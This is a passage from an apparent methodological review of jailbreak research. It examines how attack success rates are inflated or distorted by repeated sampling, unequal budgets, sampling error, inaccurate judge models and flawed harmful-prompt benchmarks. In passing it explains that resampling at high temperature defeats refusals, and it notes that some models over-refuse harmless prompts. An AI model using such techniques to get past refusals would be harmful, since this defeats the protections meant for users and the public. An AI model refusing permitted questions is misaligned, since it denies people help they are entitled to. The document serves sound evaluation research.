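They then re-ran the Generation Exploitation experiment to see how much the settings contributed. With the same 100 prompts, they drew 49 responses per prompt at each of the 49 settings, about 240,000 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one, and 49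 tries make a small chance much more likely to produce at least one success. The gain came from combining varied output with many tries. The evidence is less clear for the smaller 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues could reply that GCG's single response took a lot of computation to produce. At 500 tokens per response, the length Beyer and colleagues use for such estimates, 392 responses take 196,000 forward passes, compared with GCG's 256,000. The two attacks use similar amounts of computation, and it is coherent to ask which achieves more with the same amount. But the comparison should then also have allowed GCG to use its computation well. Sampling another 49 responses at the end would have added only about 10% to GCG's computation, and might have raised its ASR considerably.

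A reviewer could have found this fault without running any code. Chouldechova and colleagues found it in the paper's own description of the experiments.

### Asking again as a baseline

If many tries can account for most of an attack's success, the natural comparison is with the plain request sent equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison using 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods on 8 models. Chu and colleagues had tried each method about 50 times per prompt but sent each unmodified prompt only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their best method had a success rate of 88%, most of the others were below 60%, and the plain prompts reached 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%.

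The two studies used different judges, so their success rates of 83% and 88% don't show that the best attack adds only five percentage points. Even with the same judge, 160 prompts would be too few to tell those rates apart. Some of the prompts are also hardly harmful, which inflates both rates.

A more serious doubt concerns the 83% itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The classifier associated with Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who were also the source of the judge behind the 83%, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A language model with stricter instructions counted 50%, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. The 83% is therefore probably too high, especially as models tend to ramble at a temperature of 2.0. But a good part of the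 effect is real, because all three of the study's automated judges had put this model's rate at zero with one response per request.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, using 313 harmful queries sent to several models without any jailbreak. Drawing 10,000 responses per query instead of one multiplied the number of queries with at least one harmful response by 6 to 60. Drawing more responses also changed how two models ranked. Llama-3.2-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but no longer did after 1,000 responses per query.

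An attack paper that reports a best-of-50 rate should also report the best-of-50 rate for plain requests, with the same model, temperature and judge. This baseline is easy to run because it needs no attack code.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Giving every attack the same number of tries removes the most obvious unfairness, but the choice of number can still affect which attack looks stronger. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ran 11 attacks with equal numbers of calls to the target model. These included TAP, which uses a second language model to search for better prompts, and Best-of-N, which tries random variations of the prompt. On 200 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. With 200 prompts, TAP's early lead is too large to be chance. Best-of-N's 4.5-point lead could be chance, but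 TAP no longer has an advantage at 100 calls.

Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack was behind after one try but ahead by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal, in which one attack beat another by 64% to 32% under their original rules but lost by 16% to 66% under revised rules. But they changed how the losing attack searches as well as the number of responses, and they used only 50 prompts, so the size of the swing is weak evidence about the effect of the number of tries alone.

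Attacks also use resources other than calls to the target. In the tests by He and colleagues, an attack called ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR, 98.7%, and needed only about 4 calls to the target per prompt. It did this by first calling the attacker's own language model many times. Which resource matters depends on the threat model. Beyer and colleagues note that sending many cheap variations may save time and money, but that a provider could detect it more easily.

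No single budget is right for every purpose, so authors should choose theirs before they see the results, or report the whole curve of success against number of tries. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends doing both. The same problem arises with an attack's other settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) criticizes the common practice of comparing a new attack with a single configuration of each older one.

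### How much sampling error explains

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. For a success rate r measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). In the imaginary paper, this is 4.8 percentage points for the 65% rate and 4.9 for the 40% rate. The standard error of the gap is √(4.8² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gap therefore runs from about 12 to 38 points. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

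This calculation treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but both attacks were tested on the same 100. The comparison should therefore use the prompts on which only one attack succeeded. In the least favourable case, the new attack alone succeeded on 60 prompts, the older one alone on 35, and both on 5. If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant however the successes overlap.

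For rates near 0 or 100%, the simple standard error breaks down. If an attack fails on all 100 prompts, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the model could never fail. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, uses the Wilson interval instead:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 55% to 74% for 65 successes, 31% to 50% for 40, and 0% to 3.7% for none. If a model had a 3.7% chance of complying with each request on any given try, an attacker who tried every request 100 times would succeed at least once on about 98% of them. Even zero successes in one try at each of 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent attacker.

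Smaller gaps are often indistinguishable from noise. If the older attack had reached 60%, the 5-point gap would have been smaller than its standard error. An unpaired test would need more than 700 prompts for such a gap to reach the usual threshold of significance, and the common prompt sets are smaller than that. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, from a well-funded laboratory, would be inconclusive on public prompt sets alone.

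But a statistically significant difference doesn't make a comparison valid. Suppose the older attack always succeeds on 32 of the 100 prompts, succeeds 20% of the time on another 40, and never succeeds on the remaining 28. Its expected one-shot rate is 32 + 40 × 0.2 = 40%. Somebody then runs the same attack eight times on each prompt, counts any success, and gives it a new name. On the 40 prompts where the attack sometimes succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, so the expected rate is 32 + 40 × 0.83 = 65%. The gap is the same as in the imaginary paper and equally significant, although both rates come from the same attack. Testing on 1,000 prompts would shrink the standard error to about 2 points and make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

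Choosing an attack's best wording on the test prompts also produces false gaps. Suppose that 50 wordings of an attack all have a true success rate of 40%, and researchers try each of them on the same 100 prompts. By luck, the best will score about 51%. If they compare that score with an older attack's rate on prompts that weren't used to select it, the comparison will favor the new attack by about 11 points. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of prompts and measuring its success rate on another.

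### What a reviewer needs in the text

Reviewers can detect most of these faults if the paper contains the following:

| What the authors should state | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of responses per goal for each attack, and whether one success was enough | A one-shot rate next to a best-of-K rate |
| How they chose the response that went to the judge | Extra tries, if a scoring model picked one response from many |
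| Rate for unmodified prompts with the same number of tries, settings and judge | Success that comes only from asking again |
| Calls to the target, calls to other models, and when the attack stops | Unequal budgets |
| Prompts they used to develop or select the attack | A winner chosen on the test prompts |
| Settings they tried for the older attack, and the target's exact version | A weak or outdated comparison |
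| Number of prompts, with a confidence interval | A gap within sampling error |
| Result of every try on every prompt | An error in any of the rates above |

Everything except the last row fits into a short paragraph and a few extra columns. Even so, Chouldechova and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. Authors who kept the result of every try can fix the problem in a rebuttal by computing a one-shot rate from those results. Otherwise, somebody has to run the experiment again, as Chouldechova and colleagues did.

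AI companies also report attack success rates inconsistently. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Only Anthropic showed how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score.

### Proving that a weakness exists

Researchers who publish an attack can reply that they never needed a precise rate, because in security research one successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt such work from their argument, since people often attack models to find examples of bad behaviour rather than to measure how common it is.

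The reply holds for the claim that a model can fail in a certain way under stated conditions. One verified success is enough to establish that claim, even if it took 392 tries, provided a real attacker could make that many. By this standard, Huang, Gupta and colleagues found something important. They showed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would comply with many of them if somebody changed its settings and kept asking, which anyone who downloads an open model can do.

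Such a proof has three requirements. A person should confirm that the response provides what the model was supposed to withhold. The authors should also show that the plain request doesn't work just as well, since otherwise they have found a weakness in the model but not an attack. Finally, the result has to be more than a technicality. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the user supplied, which would count as a success under a loose definition but reveals nothing new.

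The reply does not justify the word "better". The claims that Generation Exploitation is more effective than GCG, that one model is safer than another, and that an attack works on most harmful requests all depend on rates.

*Do Not Write Jailbreak Papers*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, proposes a similar standard for conferences. It argues that a jailbreak paper deserves a place at a main conference if it reveals a new kind of weakness, for example in a defence that people believed to be robust, but not if it only raises the success rate of a known method by 5%. It points out that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. The author's colleagues replied that incremental work also trains people and builds knowledge, and that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it.

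Reviewers who followed the essay would spend less time on small differences between ASRs, many of which are within sampling error. They would instead have to decide whether a weakness is new and whether it matters. A review committee is better able to judge that than to re-run an attack.

A paper that proposes a defence cannot use this reply. Such a paper claims that attacks fail, and no number of examples can prove that. It needs to report an attack success rate, and a low rate means little if the attacks tested were weak.

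## How judge models miscount successful attacks

A paper on a defence can report a low attack success rate because its judge missed successful attacks, and a paper on an attack can report a high one because its judge counted failures as successes. Judges are usually software because people can't read every response. Testing two attacks on 100 goals, with 50 responses per goal for each attack, produces 10,000 responses.

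### Four kinds of judge

Human raters are the most trusted judges of whether an attack succeeded. Two or three raters read the harmful request and the response, and each decides separately. When researchers test an automated judge, they usually treat the raters' majority verdict as correct.

Early jailbreak studies often searched each response for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counted a success if they found none. This takes almost no compute and gives everyone the same result, but a response can avoid those phrases and still be useless to an attacker. Other researchers borrowed classifiers for toxic language. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, objects that these measure something else, since a harmful answer can be neutral in tone.

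A trained classifier is a language model trained further on responses that people have labelled. Many papers use the one released with HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests with testing software. It takes a description of the harmful behaviour and a response, and outputs yes or no for whether the response shows that behaviour.

A prompted chat model gets written instructions instead of extra training. These can be as short as one question or as detailed as a marking scheme. In the scheme from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the chat model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is

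(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers often count a score above 0.5 as a success, so a response with a 3 on both scales just fails, and one with a 4 and a 3 passes.

The choice of judge can determine how successful an attack appears. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. For an attack that relies on translation, phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96%), a trained classifier counted 94 (63%), and a chat model with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (3%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the chat model. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one target model and found that 31 contained neither a refusal nor any help, only a translation of the request back into English.

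The chat model was not always the strictest judge. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues note that such disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, or whether the two define success differently. Someone has to label individual responses to find out.

### How errors change a success rate

Suppose a share a of the responses really are successful under the paper's definition. Researchers describe how well a judge identifies them with these figures:

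- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.
- Precision is the share of the judge's successes that are real.
- Accuracy is the share of all responses that the judge labels correctly.

The real successes contribute TPR × a to the judge's total, and the real failures contribute FPR × (1 − a). With one response per goal, this gives

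expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On system A, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On system B, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second formula recovers the true 50% in both cases, as (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Readers of a paper that reported only the judge's 80% accuracy would have no reason to doubt the 14-point gap.

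In the imaginary paper, the judge counted 20 of the new attack's 55 failures as successes, so its FPR was 36% and its precision was 45/65, or 69%. The effect on the comparison depends on how accurately the judge labelled the older attack's responses, which gave a measured ASR of 40%. If it labelled them perfectly, the true gap is 5 points instead of 25. If its error rates were the same for both attacks, the older attack's true ASR was only about 6%, and the true gap is 39 points. Equal error rates shrink a gap without changing the order, as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, but unequal rates can create or reverse a gap.

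Judges can make more errors on some target models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report by Andriushchenko and colleagues that two different judges often mistook a style of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that attacks which confuse the target with strings of gibberish cause more false positives, because confused models invent content that judges tend to misread.

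False positives also accumulate when a paper reports a best-of-K rate. Beyer and colleagues point out that every extra response gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge mistakes 2% of failures for successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 64% of goals after 50 tries (1 − 0.98^50). The real effect is probably smaller, since most failures are plain refusals that judges seldom misread.

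### How accurate judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. Three people labelled each response, and by majority vote 270 counted as successful attacks. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 270 (45%) |
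| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 (53%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 216 (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | 0.94 | 0.17 | 50 (8%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 18 (3%) |

The classifier found nearly all the real successes but added 52 false ones. The chat models were usually right when they reported a success, but they missed between a third and almost all of the real ones. A defence tested with the chat model that missed almost all of them would look very effective even if it did not work.

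The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to test it. The chat models were also small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Mu's results suggest that a stronger chat model does much better. Mu tested six judging methods on 400 labelled responses, using the same 27-billion-parameter chat model for the five methods that need one. The StrongREJECT method was 89.5% accurate, and the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate. The most accurate method, at 92.3%, was JADES, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each.

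A second set of 330 responses contained no outright refusals and only 73 successful attacks, so a judge that called every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. On this set, a judge model using JailbreakBench's simple yes-or-no instruction was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were real ones. Each of Mu's two sets came from a team that had also developed one of the six methods, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than their overall performance.

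Gao recommends multiplying a paper's ASR by the judge's precision to remove false successes. This works on Gao's own data, where 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how often attacks succeed. If the same classifier, with its FPR of 16%, were used on a well-defended model where only 5% of attacks work, it would report an ASR of about 20%, and only a quarter of those successes would be real. Multiplying by the old precision gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula with TPR and FPR gives 5%, provided those two rates are the same on the new model, which would need to be checked.

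*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges much less reliable. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

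However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already counted as successes. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label. A judge that labels 800 plain refusals correctly and gets 55% of 200 disputed responses right is 91% accurate overall, so the two findings are less contradictory than they seem. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Mu's second set also excluded refusals. The studies also used different judges and definitions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

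Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

### Conclusions that depend on the judge

Beyer and colleagues describe a case in which human labels removed a difference between two leading models. A paper by Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The automated judge counted about 12.5% of requests as successful against o1 and 21% against Claude. A gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. Human labels in the paper's appendix put the rates at 8% and 10%, a difference well within sampling error. The judge had overcounted successes for both models, but by much more for Claude. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated rates from a chart. They accept the paper's overall findings,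 which also rest on larger internal tests.

They then ran two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a classifier from StrongREJECT, on 5.27 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's classifier consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The difference was as large as 25 points for some attacks and much smaller for others, so it could affect rankings. It also varied widely among four models derived from the same Mistral model.

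In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack had the highest attack success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it. The correction probably lowered the Best-of-N rate too much, because it treats a request with many apparent successes like a request with one, even though many are more likely to include a real success. If 30% of apparent successes are real and the judge's errors are independent, five apparent successes include at least one real success 83% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes per request before concluding that an attack worked.

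Large effects often remain when the judge changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much a guardrail contributes to a model's refusals, re-scored stored responses with four judges. All four agreed on the direction of the main effect but not on the absolute rates, partly because some counted a working outline without the harmful details as a success. The paper therefore warns against comparing its rates with those from papers that used other judges. This is another reason not to copy an older attack's success rate from an earlier paper.

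Judges can also be fooled. Gao found that superficial changes to a response, which left the harmful content intact, often changed a chat model's verdict and occasionally the classifier's. The classifier was more vulnerable to an attacker with access to its weights. These weaknesses can distort research even if nobody intends to cheat, because attacks that use a judge's verdicts to guide their search may exploit its mistakes.

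### What a useful check reports

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target model and each attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes close, breaking them down by target model and type of harm. Its judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, but the share it missed was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of the attacks in each area succeeded, the measured success rates would be about 35% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. People relabelled every response where the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This corrects human mistakes, but it can only move the labels closer to the judge's, because nobody relabelled the responses where the two had agreed.

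*DoubtProbe* (2026) had three experts label 50 responses from each type of attack. Sampling by attack ensures that a rare attack isn't represented by only two or three responses. Judges also need to be checked on models with and without defences, because their agreement with people can differ between the two. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested judges in both settings, and the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 82% of responses in one and 90% in the other.

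*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checks whether the judge's errors vary with the factor under study. A person labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, with extra responses near the judge's cut-off, where errors matter most. The judge agreed with the person on only 80% of them. But replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have changed the four success rates by between −3 and +7 points and reversed none of the main comparisons. This breakdown supports the paper's conclusions better than a higher agreement figure alone would have.

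In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 100 responses. The judge counted 47 successes and the raters 42 and 45, and each rater agreed with the judge on at least 95 responses. Overall agreement was good, but the sample covered many attacks and the paper splits the results only by prompt set, so readers can't tell whether the judge overcounts successes more for some attacks than for others. By the first rater's labels, all five of the judge's errors were false successes, out of 58 failures. That false positive rate of 9% matters little for a one-shot success rate of 47%, but it could matter a lot for the paper's best-of-10 rates.

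*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 279 conversations from eight pairings of attacking and target models. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled each conversation as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. With any violation counted as a success, the judge had an FPR of about 12% and missed about 15% of successes. But the paper's success rates count only severe violations, so the check tested an easier distinction than the one used for the results. The same judge also guided the attack. Rahman and colleagues estimate that its errors could shift an ASR by about 2.5 points, but by the formula above, a judge with these error rates would report 70% when the true rate was 80%.

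In the imaginary paper, people could label all 200 responses, as well as 200 more from the second target model that a reviewer asked for. The authors could then report their check as follows, with invented numbers:

| Attack and target model | Judge's successes that people confirm | Judge's failures that people count as successes | ASR by judge | ASR by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, first model | 45 of 65 | 0 of 35 | 65% | 45% |
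| Older attack, first model | 36 of 40 | 2 of 60 | 40% | 38% |
| New attack, second model | 27 of 30 | 1 of 70 | 30% | 28% |
| Older attack, second model | 20 of 22 | 2 of 78 | 22% | 22% |

The judge is right about 366 of the 400 responses (91.5%), but 20 of its 34 errors favour the new attack on the first model. They widen the gap from 7 points, about one standard error, to 25.

### The cost of human labels

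Beyer and colleagues ask for a manual check of about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. They do so while acknowledging the argument that automated judges, though imperfect, are the only practical way to score large experiments, and that researchers keep improving them. At two minutes per response, checking 100 takes a rater a little over three hours, and the 400 labels in the table above would take about 13 hours, which is a small part of the work behind most papers.

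Experiments with many responses per goal are harder to check, but raters don't have to read every response. One confirmed success shows that a goal was met, so raters can start with the responses the judge labelled as successes. When a defence is being tested, missed successes are the more serious error. To estimate how many there are, raters need a random sample of the responses labelled as failures, and the sample must be large if misses are rare.

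Correcting an ASR using judge error rates estimated from a small sample also makes it less certain. Suppose researchers estimate the judge's error rates on system B from 50 real successes and 50 real failures, and measure the ASR on 100 prompts. The uncorrected 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the corrected 50% has one of about 10. Two systems corrected this way would have to differ by almost 30 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing more prompts would reduce the random error in the uncorrected rate but leave it 10 points too high, so the corrected rate is still the better estimate.

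A different objection is that raters disagree too, so their labels are no firm standard. Researchers measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rahman and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of 0.73. If each rater had seen violations in half of the conversations, they would have agreed on 86.5% of the conversations. A judge model that agrees with a rater 87% of the time may therefore be about as good as a second rater, and researchers should compare its agreement rate with the rate between human raters before they conclude that the judge is inaccurate.

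A clear definition of success seems to help raters agree. In *JailMeter* (2026), three raters judged whether each of 100 responses gave a complete, clear and relevant answer to the harmful question, and their agreement was 0.86 on a multi-rater version of kappa. Random disagreement does less damage than a biased judge, provided the raters don't know which attack produced a response, because it tends to make the difference between two attacks harder to detect without favouring either.

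Adding raters does not settle disagreements about what counts as a successful attack. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response fully complies and gives specific, actionable content, while the raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted partial compliance. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give the same attack different true success rates. The request itself can also cause disagreement. If a model answers a supposedly harmful question about how adult websites charge their subscribers, one rater can correctly record that the model complied and another that the answer was harmless.

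## What harmful-prompt benchmarks measure, and how they go stale

The question about adult websites comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful prompts that papers can share to make their results easier to compare. But an attack success rate is poor evidence about safety if the prompts aren't actually harmful, if many of them repeat the same request, or if the target model has already been trained to refuse them.

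### How researchers built the common sets

Much of the literature relies on four sets of harmful prompts from 2023 and 2024. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted more than 5,700 papers that cite these sets or two related ones.

| Set | Year | Harmful prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | A language model wrote them, imitating human examples |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510, of which 400 are text only | Its developers wrote them, guided by companies' usage policies |
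| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | About 70% new, the rest mostly from earlier sets |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100, plus 100 harmless ones | 55 new, 45 from earlier sets |

AdvBench appeared in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. Its authors wrote 50 harmful requests. In each round, they showed a random five to a chat model without safety training and had it produce ten more. They alone decided what counted as harmful, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that they gave no figure for agreement between raters.

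The later sets were more careful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, based their requests on the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote them by hand. They reserved 100 for developing attacks and defences and 410 for testing, and forbade researchers to tune a method on the test requests or on anything with the same meaning. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose six kinds of harm that every major provider prohibited. They kept only prompts that the latest models refused, so the ASR for requests sent without a jailbreak was close to zero.

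The sets also share prompts. Of the 100 harmful prompts in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it. Golchin and Wetter found 25 AdvBench prompts in StrongREJECT. The four sets are therefore not independent tests of a defence.

Researchers still use these sets in 2026, often alongside newer ones. *Self-ReSET* (2026) proposes a way to train models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Its tests include jailbroken versions of StrongREJECT prompts and Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open models 264 prompts on eleven kinds of harm, first as plain requests and then in jailbroken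 form. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

### Prompts that are not harmful

For their study of jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 prohibitions in AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the share of prompts counted as successes ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, both open models. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

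Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to see whether the models were really that unsafe. They compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy, which restricts campaigning and lobbying. Complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten only ask whether the model is able or willing to help with something forbidden, so a model can answer yes without giving any of that help.

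Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With ten prompts, that requires at least eight successes, and at most one of them can be a clear violation. Chouldechova and colleagues didn't classify the other 150 prompts in the same detail, so they have no figure for the whole set.

Harmless prompts inflate success rates and make the difference between attacks look smaller. Suppose that 10 of the 100 prompts in the imaginary paper are harmless, and that the model answers them under either attack. Removing them lowers the new attack's success rate from 65% to 61% (55/90) and the older attack's from 40% to 33% (30/90), so the gap grows from 25 points to 28.

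Harmful-prompt benchmarks also reward excessive caution, because a model that refuses harmless questions gets a better safety score. The harmless half of JailbreakBench helps detect this. Each harmless prompt, such as a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations, has the same topic as a harmful one. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts and Vicuna refused 9%, so the low success rates of attacks on Llama 2 in the harmful half are partly due to its general caution.

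Some prompts have other flaws. In an earlier set, Souly and colleagues found a prompt that asks for a cancer diagnosis "based on these symptoms" but lists none. MaliciousInstruct, which Chouldechova and colleagues used to re-run Generation Exploitation, contains a question about cannabis edibles. Edibles are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily discussed them.

A request can also be plainly malicious even if the answer gives an attacker nothing new. One of HarmBench's developers searched Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that publishing a model's responses would do no harm. A high ASR on StrongREJECT is therefore evidence that a model will help with bad aims, but much weaker evidence that it gives attackers dangerous knowledge.

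Beyer and colleagues recommend limiting benchmarks to content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful, since no definition of harm is universal. Mazeika and colleagues filtered out requests that many people could have innocent reasons to make. Restricting prompts this way makes the labels more reliable, but the easiest way to make a prompt's purpose clear is to state it in the prompt. Golchin and Wetter object that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would rarely use. A benchmark made up entirely of harmful prompts can therefore be a poor sample of what attackers send.

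### How duplicates shrink the sample

Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model that complies with only those 24 requests gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.6%, the same as a model that fails on 24 different subjects.

Golchin and Wetter measured repetition across whole prompt sets. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared every pair of prompts on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% of its 200 standard requests counted as duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a maths sample of the same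 size.

These counts depend on the threshold, and prompts with the same sentence pattern can look similar even when their subjects differ. Golchin and Wetter used a threshold of 0.9 for their own experiments and kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, which reduced AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

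effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average group size, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For AdvBench, m is 520/207, or about 2.5. If a model's results are always the same within a group, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 207. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for 520 independent prompts. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 296. The formula is for groups of equal size, and a few large groups, such as the bomb requests, would reduce the effective sample further.

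Many papers use only part of a prompt set, and Beyer and colleagues found that authors often give little or no explanation of how they picked the prompts. *Self-ReSET* uses a random sample of 200 from a pool of 10,857 jailbreak prompts that covers 20 jailbreak methods. That is enough to roughly estimate the overall success rate, but it leaves about ten prompts per method if the pool is balanced. A 50% success rate on ten prompts has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

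Applying more attacks to the same prompts does not solve this. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 prompts for each kind of harm, and every attack transforms those same prompts. If a model fails on 20% of the 24, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, however many attacks the testers ran. Partly for this reason, MLCommons doesn't publish individual models' results by kind of harm. Maple and colleagues want to add margins of error before publishing them, and these margins should also allow for the judge's mistakes.

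### Why contamination is different for refusals

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies, in the data used to train a model or defence. A model that has memorised some answers to a maths test gains mainly on those problems, because each problem has its own answer. In a harmful-prompt benchmark the correct response to every item is a refusal, so a model that learns to refuse whatever resembles the public prompts can pass the whole benchmark, including items it never saw in training. The repetitive wording of sets like AdvBench probably makes this easier. The same model may comply when somebody phrases the request differently.

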